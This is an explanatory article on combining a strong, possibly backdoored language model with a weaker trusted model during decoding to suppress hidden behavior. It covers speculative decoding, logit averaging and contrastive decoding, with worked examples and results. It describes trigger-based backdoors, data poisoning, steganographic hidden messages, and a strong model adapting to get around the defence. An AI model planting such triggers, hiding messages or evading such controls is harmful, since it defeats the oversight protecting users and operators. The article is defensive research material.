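# Mixing a strong and a weak language model during decoding as a safety measure

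## What does it mean to mix two models, and what should it prevent?

Mixing a strong and a weak language model during decoding means using both to produce one answer. A language model estimates what text is likely to come next, and decoding turns those estimates into writing. The strong model is the more capable of the two, but the people who run it suspect that it has hidden behavior, meaning harmful or unwanted output that ordinary testing does not reveal. The weak model is less capable but trusted, because there is some reason to think it lacks that behavior. Mixing the two is meant to produce answers nearly as good as the strong model's own, in which the hidden behavior appears rarely or never.

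Engineers first paired large and small models for speed, as in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) combined models to stop them from reproducing copyrighted training text, and other researchers have since applied much the same mathematics to planted behavior and to secret messages. Most of these methods leave the strong model unchanged, which is a large part of their appeal because filtering a leading model's training data and retraining the model is prohibitively expensive.

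### How a language model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The decoding program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end token.

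*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many variations of decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature rescales the logits before the softmax step, and a higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. In every case, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

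The strong and weak models read the same text and produce next-token distributions p_S and p_W, respectively. A rule combines these into a third distribution, m, from which the program samples the next token. Both models then read that token, and the process repeats.

### How far apart are the two models?

Suppose a coding assistant must name a function for hashing stored passwords, and its vocabulary has only three tokens: bcrypt, sha256 and md5. Bcrypt is the sound choice and md5 is badly insecure. The strong model's logits are 1.10, 0 and 1.79, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The weak model gives bcrypt the highest probability.

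| Token | p_S | p_W | Probability ratio, p_S / p_W | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| sha256 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| md5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 |

The probability ratio compares the models on a single token. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the strong model's probability for each token, which gives here 0.3 × ln 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.33 + 0.6 × ln 6, or about 0.76 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.57 nats. The max divergence, also known as the infinity-Rényi divergence, is the largest log ratio in the table, ln 6, or 1.79 nats. The overlap is the sum of the last column, 0.5. It equals one minus the total variation distance, another standard measure of difference, and ranges from 0, when no token has a nonzero probability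 under both models, to 1, when their distributions are identical.

Max divergence is the strictest of these measures. If m has a max divergence of *d* from p_W, then no output, and no set of outputs, is more than *e* to the power *d* times as probable under m as under the weak model. KL divergence gives no such ceiling because it is an average, and a rare output can add little to it even when the two probabilities differ enormously. For example, a token with a probability of one in a thousand under the strong model and one in a billion under the weak one is a million times as probable under the strong model. This makes the max divergence at least 13.8 nats but adds only 0.014 to the KL divergence. The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal for behavior that appears once in a thousand answers. Overlap indicates how often the two models can agree on an output at all.

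The probability ratios of individual tokens multiply over an answer. If ten tokens in a row are each 6 times as probable under the strong model as under the weak one, the passage they form is about 60 million times as probable under the strong model, although no single token looks very strange.

### Hidden behavior, and why reading the output may miss it

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can plant one by altering a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples, adding a few words or symbols to the instructions and replacing the proper responses with the ones the attacker wants. An attacker can also poison the web text used in the first stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025)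 trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents, 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an evaluator who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong.

A model can reproduce memorized text without being attacked. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered two entire in-copyright books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reader would recognize those books, but a programmer who receives twenty lines of somebody else's code has no easy way to find out where they came from, because the model keeps no record of its sources.

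Planted flaws in code and secret messages are even harder to detect. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking material so that nobody suspects it is there. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that inspection alone cannot detect some of these messages, however capable the inspector, and that the same holds for some security holes in long programs. The paper illustrates this with three generated pictures of a horse in a meadow, one of which encodes a made-up credit card number. Nothing in that picture reveals the number, but the model that made the picture rates it as far more likely than the other models do. This is the best argument for using a second model. Evidence that is missing from the text may still be present in the difference between the two models' probability distributions, and a rule that limits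 that difference also limits how much information a hidden message can contain.

Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through innocuous data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait.

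### What earns a weaker model its trust?

The most concrete reason to trust the weak model is that its training data was curated. Nobody can check all the text behind a leading model, but a developer can choose a reliable source and check a small collection thoroughly. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation and its drawback, which is that a small collection supports only a small model. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), He, Hayase and colleagues accepted that limit. They trained TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, entirely on openly licensed text, to serve as the trusted partner of models up to Llama 3.1 70B. A related approach is to filter out a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text relevant to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters,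 and the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The resulting models lacked the knowledge, though they could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

Small models also tend to memorize less. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports an extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* of 1.21% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 20.91% for the 70-billion-parameter version. An older or smaller model may also have a longer track record, because it costs less to test and more people have had time to find its faults.

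The remaining ground is inability, since a model that cannot plan a deception cannot carry one out. Google DeepMind made this kind of argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model lacked the stealth or situational awareness that covert sabotage requires. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers object that severe harm does not always require stealth. Their examples include Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. A weak model can write an update like that, so inability is a reason to rule out only the harms that require skill.

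So a model's weakness alone gives little protection. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked about as well on a model of 600 million parameters as on one of 13 billion. Li, Liu and colleagues note that most public small models learned from much the same web pages as the large ones, so they may contain the same poisoned or copyrighted text. Cloud and colleagues also saw traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data only when both came from the same base model, which is a reason to avoid a weak model that is built from the strong model's base and trained on its output.

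The methods require the weak model to give the hidden behavior in question a low probability, but not to be harmless in general. Vyas and colleagues call a model "safe" with respect to a text if it trained without access to that text, whatever else is wrong with it. The CLEANGEN method even tolerates a weak model with its own backdoor, provided a different attacker put it there. Trust in the weak model therefore covers only particular outputs, and it fails where the weak model itself gives the bad output a high probability. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) quantifies this. In the password example, the weak model gives md5 a probability of 0.1, and the negative logarithm of 0.1 is 2.3 nats. A rule that lets m diverge from p_W by 2.3 nats would therefore permit m to choose md5 every time.

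### Ways for the weak model to take part

In speculative decoding, the weak model proposes several tokens and the strong model checks them in a single pass. The standard acceptance rule reproduces the strong model's distribution p_S exactly, so using the weak model this way only makes decoding faster.

Mixing can also mean blending the two models' probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues average the models' logits, with a weight that the operator can adjust. Contrastive decoding instead subtracts one model's scores from the other's to strengthen the differences between them.

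Token replacement keeps most of the strong model's tokens. CLEANGEN compares the probabilities the two models give each token the strong model picks, and replaces the token with one from the weak model if the strong model's probability is at least 20 times the weak model's. Anchored Decoding instead samples each token from the distribution closest to p_S among those within a set KL divergence of p_W.

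A weak model can also judge or edit whole answers. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes small "guardian" models that screen requests and finished replies. Kalai and colleagues' procedure also works on finished answers, but it compares their probabilities under several models and returns nothing if a set number of draws produces no answer that the models agree on enough.

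Finally, the two models can take turns writing. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) picks at random which model writes next, and trains the strong model to write text that the weak one can continue.

Applied to the password example, these rules give md5 the following probabilities.

| Role of the weak model | Rule | Probability of md5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sample from p_S | 0.60 |
| Drafts | Standard speculative decoding | 0.60 |
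| Blends | Average the two probabilities | 0.35 |
| Blends | Average the two logits | 0.29 |
| Replaces | Redraw from p_W if the ratio is above 5 | 0.06 |
| Limits | Keep the max divergence from p_W within ln 2 | 0.20 at most |
| Judges | Redraw so that m is proportional to the smaller probability | 0.20 |
| Takes turns | Toss a fair coin for each token | 0.35 |

The ranking depends on the settings. With CLEANGEN's own threshold of 20, md5 would pass with its ratio of 6 and keep its probability of 0.60. Tossing a coin to choose which model writes each token is the same as averaging their probabilities. The two methods differ once a turn lasts longer than one token, because the strong model then writes a whole stretch by itself.

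Combining two models' distributions token by token also requires the models to share a vocabulary, and many pairs don't. He et al. gave TinyComma the Llama 3.1 vocabulary for this reason, and they built a second version of their method that works on bytes, where an English token is about four bytes.

### Three cases to keep apart

How much protection any of this gives depends on where the hidden behavior came from.

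A flaw in the strong model may be accidental. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, documents a probable case. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, coding tasks, some with irrelevant details about the customer. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to do this, and suggests that it is a side effect of political training. Nobody designed such a flaw to go undetected when the model is compared with another, so a weak model of separate origin has a fair chance of exposing it. A weak model derived from the strong one may not expose it, because a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses showed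 the same bias, often more strongly.

A planted backdoor is different because somebody designed it, though the designer may not have considered mixing. Nearly all the experimental evidence on backdoors comes from attacks designed without mixing in mind. The CLEANGEN experiments used backdoored models that other teams had already published, and Li, Liu and colleagues planted their own bad data by ordinary fine-tuning. In these experiments, the strong model gives the attacker's words a high probability and the weak model gives them a low one, which is the difference the defenses look for. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the defenses would stop an attacker who knows how they work.

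The hardest case is a strong model that adapts to the defense, either because its maker planned for the defense or because training under the mixing rule rewarded getting around it. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rules out predictable handoffs during training because the strong model could learn to avoid them. Stopping a fixed set of old backdoors is poor evidence that a defense will work against such a model. A mathematical bound is better evidence if it holds for every possible p_S, as the ceiling from max divergence does. But such a bound helps only if the weak model already gives the harmful output a low probability.

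## Does speculative decoding change what the strong model says?

In speculative decoding, the weak model drafts tokens and the strong model checks them, which often produces text two or three times as fast as the strong model does alone. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that Google uses the method in its AI Overviews. Popular programs for serving models, including vLLM and SGLang, also support it. The standard form reproduces the strong model's distribution, p_S, so it preserves any hidden behavior in that model. It can be a safety measure only if the rule for accepting or replacing tokens is changed.

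### How drafting and checking work

Teams at Google and DeepMind published the algorithm within a few months of each other, Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* and DeepMind (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Both used the fact that a large model can score several existing tokens in about the time it takes to write one new token. Writing a token requires moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and scoring several existing tokens requires only one such transfer.

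Each round has four steps:

1. The weak model drafts a few tokens, say four, drawing each from p_W in the usual way.
2. The strong model reads the whole draft in one pass, which yields p_S at every drafted position and at the position after the last one.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p_S(x)/p_W(x)). It always keeps a token that is at least as probable under the strong model as under the weak one, and it sometimes discards a token that the weak model overrates.
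4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the normalized positive part of p_S − p_W. That is, it subtracts the weak model's probabilities from the strong model's, sets negative results to zero and rescales the remainder to add up to 1. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from p_S.

A round with four drafted tokens therefore adds between one and five tokens to the answer.

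### Why the output follows p_S exactly

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and an attacker has trained the strong model to favor A.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_S | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| p_W | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of acceptance, if drafted | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
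| Output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The program accepts 60% of drafts. A is the only token more probable under the strong model than under the weak one, so every replacement is an A, and the output distribution is again p_S.

The general proof follows the same lines. A token x can enter the answer if the weak model drafts it and the program accepts it. This happens with probability p_W(x) × min(1, p_S(x)/p_W(x)), which simplifies to min(p_S(x), p_W(x)). Summing this over the vocabulary gives the overall acceptance rate, α, which is by definition the overlap of the two distributions.

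Otherwise x enters as a replacement. The program rejects a draft with probability 1 − α. The positive part of p_S(x) − p_W(x) is the same as p_S(x) − min(p_S(x), p_W(x)), and over the whole vocabulary these differences also add up to 1 − α. Normalizing divides by 1 − α, the chance of a rejection multiplies by 1 − α, and the two cancel. The total probability of x is then

min(p_S(x), p_W(x)) + p_S(x) − min(p_S(x), p_W(x)) = p_S(x).

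This holds at every position, whatever text comes before it, so whole answers also follow the strong model's distribution. The proof works for any p_W, so the output distribution is the same whether the weak model is excellent, useless or malicious.

The output would not match p_S if the program drew replacements from p_S itself. In the example, the output probabilities would be 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14.

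The weak model does affect speed. If the program accepts each drafted token independently with probability α, a round with γ drafted tokens yields (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α) tokens on average, or about 2.3 when α is 0.6 and γ is 4. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* reports that when a model with 77 million parameters drafted for one with 11 billion on English-to-German translation, 62% of drafted tokens were accepted and decoding sped up by a factor of 2.6. A drafter ten times larger raised acceptance to 71%, but the speedup fell to 1.4 because drafting took longer. Even a lookup table of which token tends to follow which had about a fifth of its drafted tokens accepted.

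Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using a drafter with 4 billion. Decoding was 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. The model solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with speculative decoding and 45.1% without it, which they treat as parity. They note that the match they prove is exact only up to rounding error.

### What happens to hidden behavior

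In the example, the attacker's word, A, keeps its probability of 0.6, although the weak model alone would choose it only a third as often. Even if the weak model gave A no probability, the output would still contain A 60% of the time. Decoding would be slower because the two models would overlap less, but a user could notice no other effect. Li and colleagues tested speculative decoding as a baseline in the CLEANGEN experiments, and four of the five backdoors worked about as often as with no defense, or more often.

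If the strong model drafts and the weak model checks instead, the same proof with the names swapped shows that the output follows p_W. The program still accepts 60% of drafts, but the probability of A drops to 0.2, and those of B and C rise to 0.5 and 0.3, matching the weak model. This removes the hidden behavior, but it also removes the capabilities that made the strong model worth using, and it takes more compute than running the weak model alone.

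An exact rule can thus reproduce either model but not a mixture of the two. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, deliberately departs from the exact rule to make a model refuse harmful requests.

### Does the guarantee hold in practice?

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out bugs or shortcuts in the software that runs it. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, looked for them in version 0.19 of vLLM. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, so the program should accept a drafted token only when it is the strong model's top choice. Apart from rounding, the answer should match the strong model's own byte for byte.

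The main experiment had 16,783 samples and three pairs of models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion. The 953 prompts included harmful requests, tests of social bias and truthfulness, and general-knowledge questions as a control. An expansion of 48,072 samples added new random seeds, a compressed drafter, a different number format and a much larger pair of models.

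The expansion also tested a deliberately harmful drafter. Kadadekar fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of better and worse replies with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the worse ones. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful test requests, compared with 93% for the original. When it drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those with the ordinary drafter.

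In the main experiment, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs from speculative decoding (about 91%) matched those of the strong model alone. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding, and only ten of them changed the safety classifier's verdict. The strong models refused 79%, 97% and 98% of the harmful requests, with or without speculative decoding. Using a different number format changed a large share of the outputs but changed no safety rate by more than 2.7 percentage points.

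The identical outputs are the study's most convincing evidence. The comparisons of safety rates are weaker, because they could reliably detect only differences of about 7 or 8 percentage points within a pair, and the Qwen models were already refusing nearly everything. Llama 3.1 70B, with an 8-billion-parameter drafter, refused 84% of harmful requests, but Kadadekar did not run the 70B model alone, so that figure has no baseline. The study also did not test temperatures above zero, other serving programs, or variants in which the drafter proposes a branching tree of continuations.

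Kadadekar asked whether a bad weak model could corrupt a good strong one. The mathematics is the same whether the weak model's influence is good or bad, so the result also gives little reason to hope that a good weak model will correct a bad strong one.

### Rules relaxed for speed

The exact rule rejects many tokens that would have done no harm, so engineers have designed looser rules that accept more drafts and let the output distribution differ from p_S. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distributions for the main types of looser rule. Applied to the example, these rules give the following results.

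| Rule | Drafts accepted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lenience of 0.5 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Check against an equal mixture of p_S and p_W | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Accept any token at least half as probable as the strong model's favorite | 70% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Accept everything if the overlap is above 0.5, otherwise use p_S | 100% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

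*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* introduced lenience. The program multiplies p_W(x) by a factor ℓ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with p_S(x), so it accepts the weak model's tokens more often. No token can then be more than 1/ℓ times as probable as it is under the strong model. In the translation test, lowering ℓ from 1 to 0.1 raised the acceptance rate from 62% to 84% and the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times.

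Checking drafted tokens against a mixture produces samples from exactly that mixture. The earlier proof still applies, with the mixture in place of p_S. Under the rule that accepts any token sufficiently probable under the strong model, the strong model only determines which tokens are permitted, and the weak model's probabilities determine the choice among them.

*DIVERSED* (Wang, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that limits what any such rule can achieve. The rejection rate plus the total variation distance between the output and p_S can never be smaller than the distance between p_W and p_S, which is 0.4 in the example. The equal mixture reaches this minimum with 0.2 of each, and lenience of 0.5 reaches it with a rejection rate of 0.1 and a distance of 0.3. Once a rule is at the minimum, it can reject fewer drafts only by distorting the output more. DIVERSED tries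 to put the distortion where it matters least by training a small network to choose the mixing weight from the context. In a word problem, for example, starting a sentence with "so" instead of "and" is harmless, but accepting a wrong sum of money makes the answer wrong.

*Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that these results concern the next token and do not carry over easily to longer texts. The results also assume that the program fixes its reference distribution before it sees the draft. *Cactus* (2026) instead raises the probability of whichever token the weak model drafted, while keeping the adjusted distribution within a set KL divergence from the strong model's.

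The loss of quality is easy to miss on simple tests. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared one rule of the "sufficiently probable" type with exact decoding under the same restriction on tokens. The gap was 0.38 percentage points on grade-school arithmetic and 6.67 on competition mathematics. Most of the damage from relaxed rules seems to come from tokens that the weak model greatly overrates. In a programming test, exact decoding solved about 75% of problems. A mixture rule with a ceiling on such tokens did equally well at every setting, but a version without the ceiling solved between 50% and 66%. The loss also depends on the type of task. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running AI agents on small devices, relaxes the rule only for drafts that are close to the strong model's top choice. Relaxing the rule further hardly changed accuracy on coding problems (84.6% to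 85.7%), but accuracy on following instructions fell from 85.7% to 76.3%.

Relaxing the rule for accepting drafts reduces safety more than ability. Zhang and colleagues scored six relaxed rules from 0 (performs like the weak model) to 1 (performs like the strong one). With Qwen3 models, the average was 0.905 on coding and arithmetic but 0.744 on resistance to manipulative prompts. With Llama models, the averages were 0.866 and 0.719. Resistance often began to decline when the program accepted about 30% of drafts, while ability often didn't begin to decline until about 70%. The first few tokens mattered most because they tend to determine whether the model refuses. Checking those tokens more strictly recovered much of the lost resistance and barely reduced speed.

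These tests also ran at temperature zero, where Kadadekar had found no effect from a relaxed rule called typical acceptance. The two findings are compatible because typical acceptance becomes almost identical to the exact rule at temperature zero in Kadadekar's setup, while several of the rules Zhang and colleagues tested can still accept a token other than the strong model's most likely one.

### Would a relaxed rule stop a backdoor?

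In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the small models were less safe, so moving the output toward them did harm. The same drift might help when the weak model is the trustworthy one, and every relaxed rule in the table above does make the attacker's word less likely. But a triggered backdoor usually makes the strong model far more confident in that word than it is in the table. Suppose p_S(A) is 0.99, p_W(A) is 0.01, and B has the remaining probability under both models.

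Lenience of 0.5 then lowers the probability of A only to 0.98, because it lets B have at most twice its tiny probability under the strong model. The rule based on overlap leaves A at 0.99, since it uses the weak model only where the two models already agree. Accepting any token at least half as probable as the most probable one raises A to 1, because no other token qualifies. Rules made for speed tend to follow the strong model where it is most certain, which is a poor policy when an attacker has caused that certainty. Only the equal mixture makes much difference, and it still produces the attacker's word half the time.

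Lenience provides protection if the models also swap roles. The strong model drafts, and the program accepts each token with probability min(1, p_W(x)/(ℓ × p_S(x))), drawing any replacement from the normalized positive part of p_W − p_S. No token can then be more than 1/ℓ times as probable as under the weak model, which limits the max divergence. With ℓ at 0.5, the triggered backdoor produces its word 2% of the time instead of 99%. In the original example, A has probability 0.4, so the output keeps some of the strong model's preferences. However, the speedup is lost because the strong model now has to write every draft.

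## What happens when the two models' predictions are averaged or subtracted?

Averaging the two models' predictions moves the output toward the weak trusted model's. This weakens whatever only the strong model does, including its hidden behavior and its extra ability. Subtracting the weak model's predictions from the strong model's has the opposite effect. Engineers subtract to get better text, and auditors do it to expose hidden behavior. Subtraction can also suppress unwanted behavior, but only if the subtracted model has that behavior.

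### Two kinds of average

A linear mixture averages the probabilities. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the strong model, it is

m(x) = w × p_S(x) + (1 − w) × p_W(x).

A logit average applies the same weights to the two models' raw scores and then runs softmax on the result. A model's logit for a token equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant, which is the same for every token and drops out in the softmax step. Averaging logits is therefore the same as averaging log probabilities, which gives

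m(x) = p_S(x)^w × p_W(x)^(1 − w) / Z.

The numerator is a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities, and Z is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. In the password example, equal weights give numerators of 0.42 for bcrypt, 0.17 for sha256 and 0.24 for md5. Z is 0.84, so the probability of md5 is 0.24/0.84, or 0.29, as listed earlier.

A linear mixture gives a token a reasonable probability if either model does. Averaging the models' logits is equivalent, after normalization, to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. That mean is small if either probability is small, so the weak model can nearly rule out a token on its own. Most safety work has averaged logits for this reason.

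Another argument for the equal logit average is that, of all possible distributions, it has the smallest total KL divergence from the two models. That total is 2 ln(1/Z), or 0.34 nats in the password example. Li, Liu and colleagues took the method from Vyas and colleagues' work on copyright, where one version of the algorithm outputs this average. However, the total KL divergence grows without limit as the two distributions stop overlapping, because Z approaches zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the models disagree most, such as when a backdoor has just been triggered.

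### A confident strong model overrides the average

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, one harmful and one harmless, and the weak model gives the harmful one a probability of 10^-6. The odds of the harmful token are its probability divided by that of the harmless one. Averaging the two models' logits with equal weights gives the geometric mean of their odds.

If the strong model gives the harmful token a probability of 1 − 10^-6, its odds are a million to one in favor and the weak model's are a million to one against, so they cancel and the harmful token gets a probability of 0.5. If the strong model's probability is 1 − 10^-12, its odds are a trillion to one in favor. Multiplying these by the weak model's odds gives a million to one. The square root of that is a thousand to one, so the harmful token gets a probability of about 0.999.

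| Strong model's probability for the harmful token | Equal linear mixture | Equal logit average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 − 10^-6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − 10^-12 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

The logit average works very well when the strong model is moderately confident in the harmful token but fails when it is extremely confident. It would be hard to tell which of the last two rows applies by running the strong model alone, because it would pick the harmful token almost every time in both.

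With a smaller weight, the strong model must be more confident to make a harmful token likely, but no weight above zero caps that token's probability, because logits have no upper limit. With *w* at 0.2, the strong model's odds must reach 10^24 to one before the harmful token gets a probability of 0.5. The linear mixture does cap the probability, at w + (1 − w) × p_W(x). With equal weights, this cap is about one half, which is no protection if a single token can do the damage. Lowering it to one in a thousand would mean using the strong model for about one token in a thousand. Rules that directly cap the probability ratio hold no matter how confident the strong model is.

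### Does averaging clean up a model in practice?

In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of logit averaging, on nine models with 160 million to 15.5 billion parameters. Training a clean small model from scratch was too expensive, so they instead fine-tuned large public models on one of three sets of bad data, most of it written with ChatGPT. They penalized changes to the models' parameters to preserve their general ability. For the clean models, they used unmodified smaller models from the same families.

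The first set contained 300 questions and phrases paired with subtly insulting replies, as an example of poisoned data. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on it and averaged its logits with those of the original Llama 2 7B. The table gives results at a temperature of 0.2, with the average number of tokens that matched the planted reply in the second column. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and LAMBADA tests prediction of a passage's last word.

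| Weight on the poisoned model | Matching tokens | LogiQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9 | 0.403 | 0.763 |
| 0.8 | 59.1 | 0.389 | 0.770 |
| 0.6 | 43.5 | 0.363 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 26.8 | 0.359 | 0.770 |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.352 | 0.768 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.762 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.749 |

At a weight of 0.4, the average removed 84% of the matching tokens and kept about 60% of the larger model's advantage in reasoning. On LAMBADA, the mixture did slightly better than either model alone, which can happen when two models of similar quality make different mistakes.

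The second set contained 300 code snippets with odd function names and rarely used libraries, which stood in for copyrighted code. CodeLlama 13B learned these, and CodeLlama 7B was the clean model. The count of completions that copied at least eight tokens in a row fell from 0.185 to 0.024 at a weight of 0.6 and to zero at 0.4. The share of programming problems solved within ten attempts fell only from 49.3% to 48.5% at 0.6 and 47.8% at 0.4. These are good results, but the total number of matching tokens fell more slowly, from 28.8 to 17.5 at 0.6 and 7.8 at 0.4, so at 0.6 the mixture was breaking up long copied passages more than removing copied material. The clean model also solved 45.7% of the problems on its own, so mixing the two models was unlikely to reduce performance much.

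The loss of ability from averaging is easier to see when the two models differ more in ability. When StarCoder 15.5B, trained on the same snippets, was given a weight of 0.4 in an average with the clean 3B version, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 30.5% to 26.0%, about halfway to the small model's 21.6%. The number of matching tokens fell from 4.5 to 3.0, a little more than halfway to the small model's 1.8, so the gain in protection was nearly proportional to the loss of ability.

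A better clean partner reduces the loss in performance. Li, Liu and colleagues paired a poisoned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters with clean versions that had 160 million and 1 billion parameters. At a weight of 0.4, both pairings cut the matching tokens from 6.2 to about 0.5, but the LAMBADA score fell from 0.640 to 0.510 with the smaller partner and only to 0.619 with the larger one.

Averaging removed a smaller share of the matching tokens when the model had trained on the poisoned data for longer. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B on that data for 25, 50 or 75 steps, and an equal average left 12%, 28% and 43% of the matching tokens, respectively. We would expect this from the two-token example if longer training makes the model more certain of its planted replies.

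The third set held 400 invented items of personal data, such as addresses, passwords and private keys, which were even harder to suppress. The Llama 2 pair produced 6.6 matching tokens at every weight from 1.0 down to 0.6, and 5.9 at a weight of 0.4. The number dropped sharply only at a weight of 0.3, to 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the clean model alone. No single weight is safe for every kind of memorized text, and an operator who does not know what is hidden cannot tell which weight is low enough.

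Li, Liu and colleagues also tried changing the weight partway through an answer, so that the poisoned Llama model wrote the first two tokens by itself and the clean model wrote the rest. The count of replies with four planted tokens in a row fell from 6.2 to less than 0.1, and the LAMBADA score did not change. But LAMBADA asks for a single word, and two tokens are usually enough for that, so the large Llama model wrote nearly all of the answers on that test, whereas it would write almost none of a long answer.

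Averaging takes more compute because both models must run for every token, but speculative decoding with the clean model as drafter can recover some of the speed.

These results are encouraging for accidental memorization, but less so for anything designed to last. Fine-tuning added the bad data at the end of training, and the smaller model in each pair had otherwise been trained on similar text, so the bad data accounted for much of the difference between the two models. The clean Llama model was also more than half the size of the poisoned one. A trusted model trained on a small curated collection would probably be much weaker, and its predictions would differ from the strong model's in many ways unrelated to the poison.

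### Subtracting the weaker model

Nothing in the formula for the logit average prevents *w* from exceeding 1. The weak model's weight is then negative, and with *a* standing for w − 1, the mixed logits are

strong logits + a × (strong logits − weak logits).

Subtracting the weak model's predictions moves the output further from the weak model than the strong model already is. In the password example, setting *a* to 1 raises the probability of md5 from 0.60 to 0.95.

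*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which was meant to improve long passages of text and was unrelated to safety. Language models tend to repeat themselves or wander off the topic, and small models do so more than large ones. Subtracting a small model's predictions can therefore reduce these faults. Contrastive decoding searches for the text with the highest value of log p_S − log p_W, which is what the formula above amounts to when *a* is very large.

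The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is a poor guide on its own. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10^-9 and the small model gave it 8 × 10^-14. The ratio between these tiny numbers is so large that "NetMessage" had the highest score of all. The opposite error affects easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 1, so the correct token scores close to zero. Contrastive decoding deals with both errors by considering only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token. Without this restriction, a standard measure of similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

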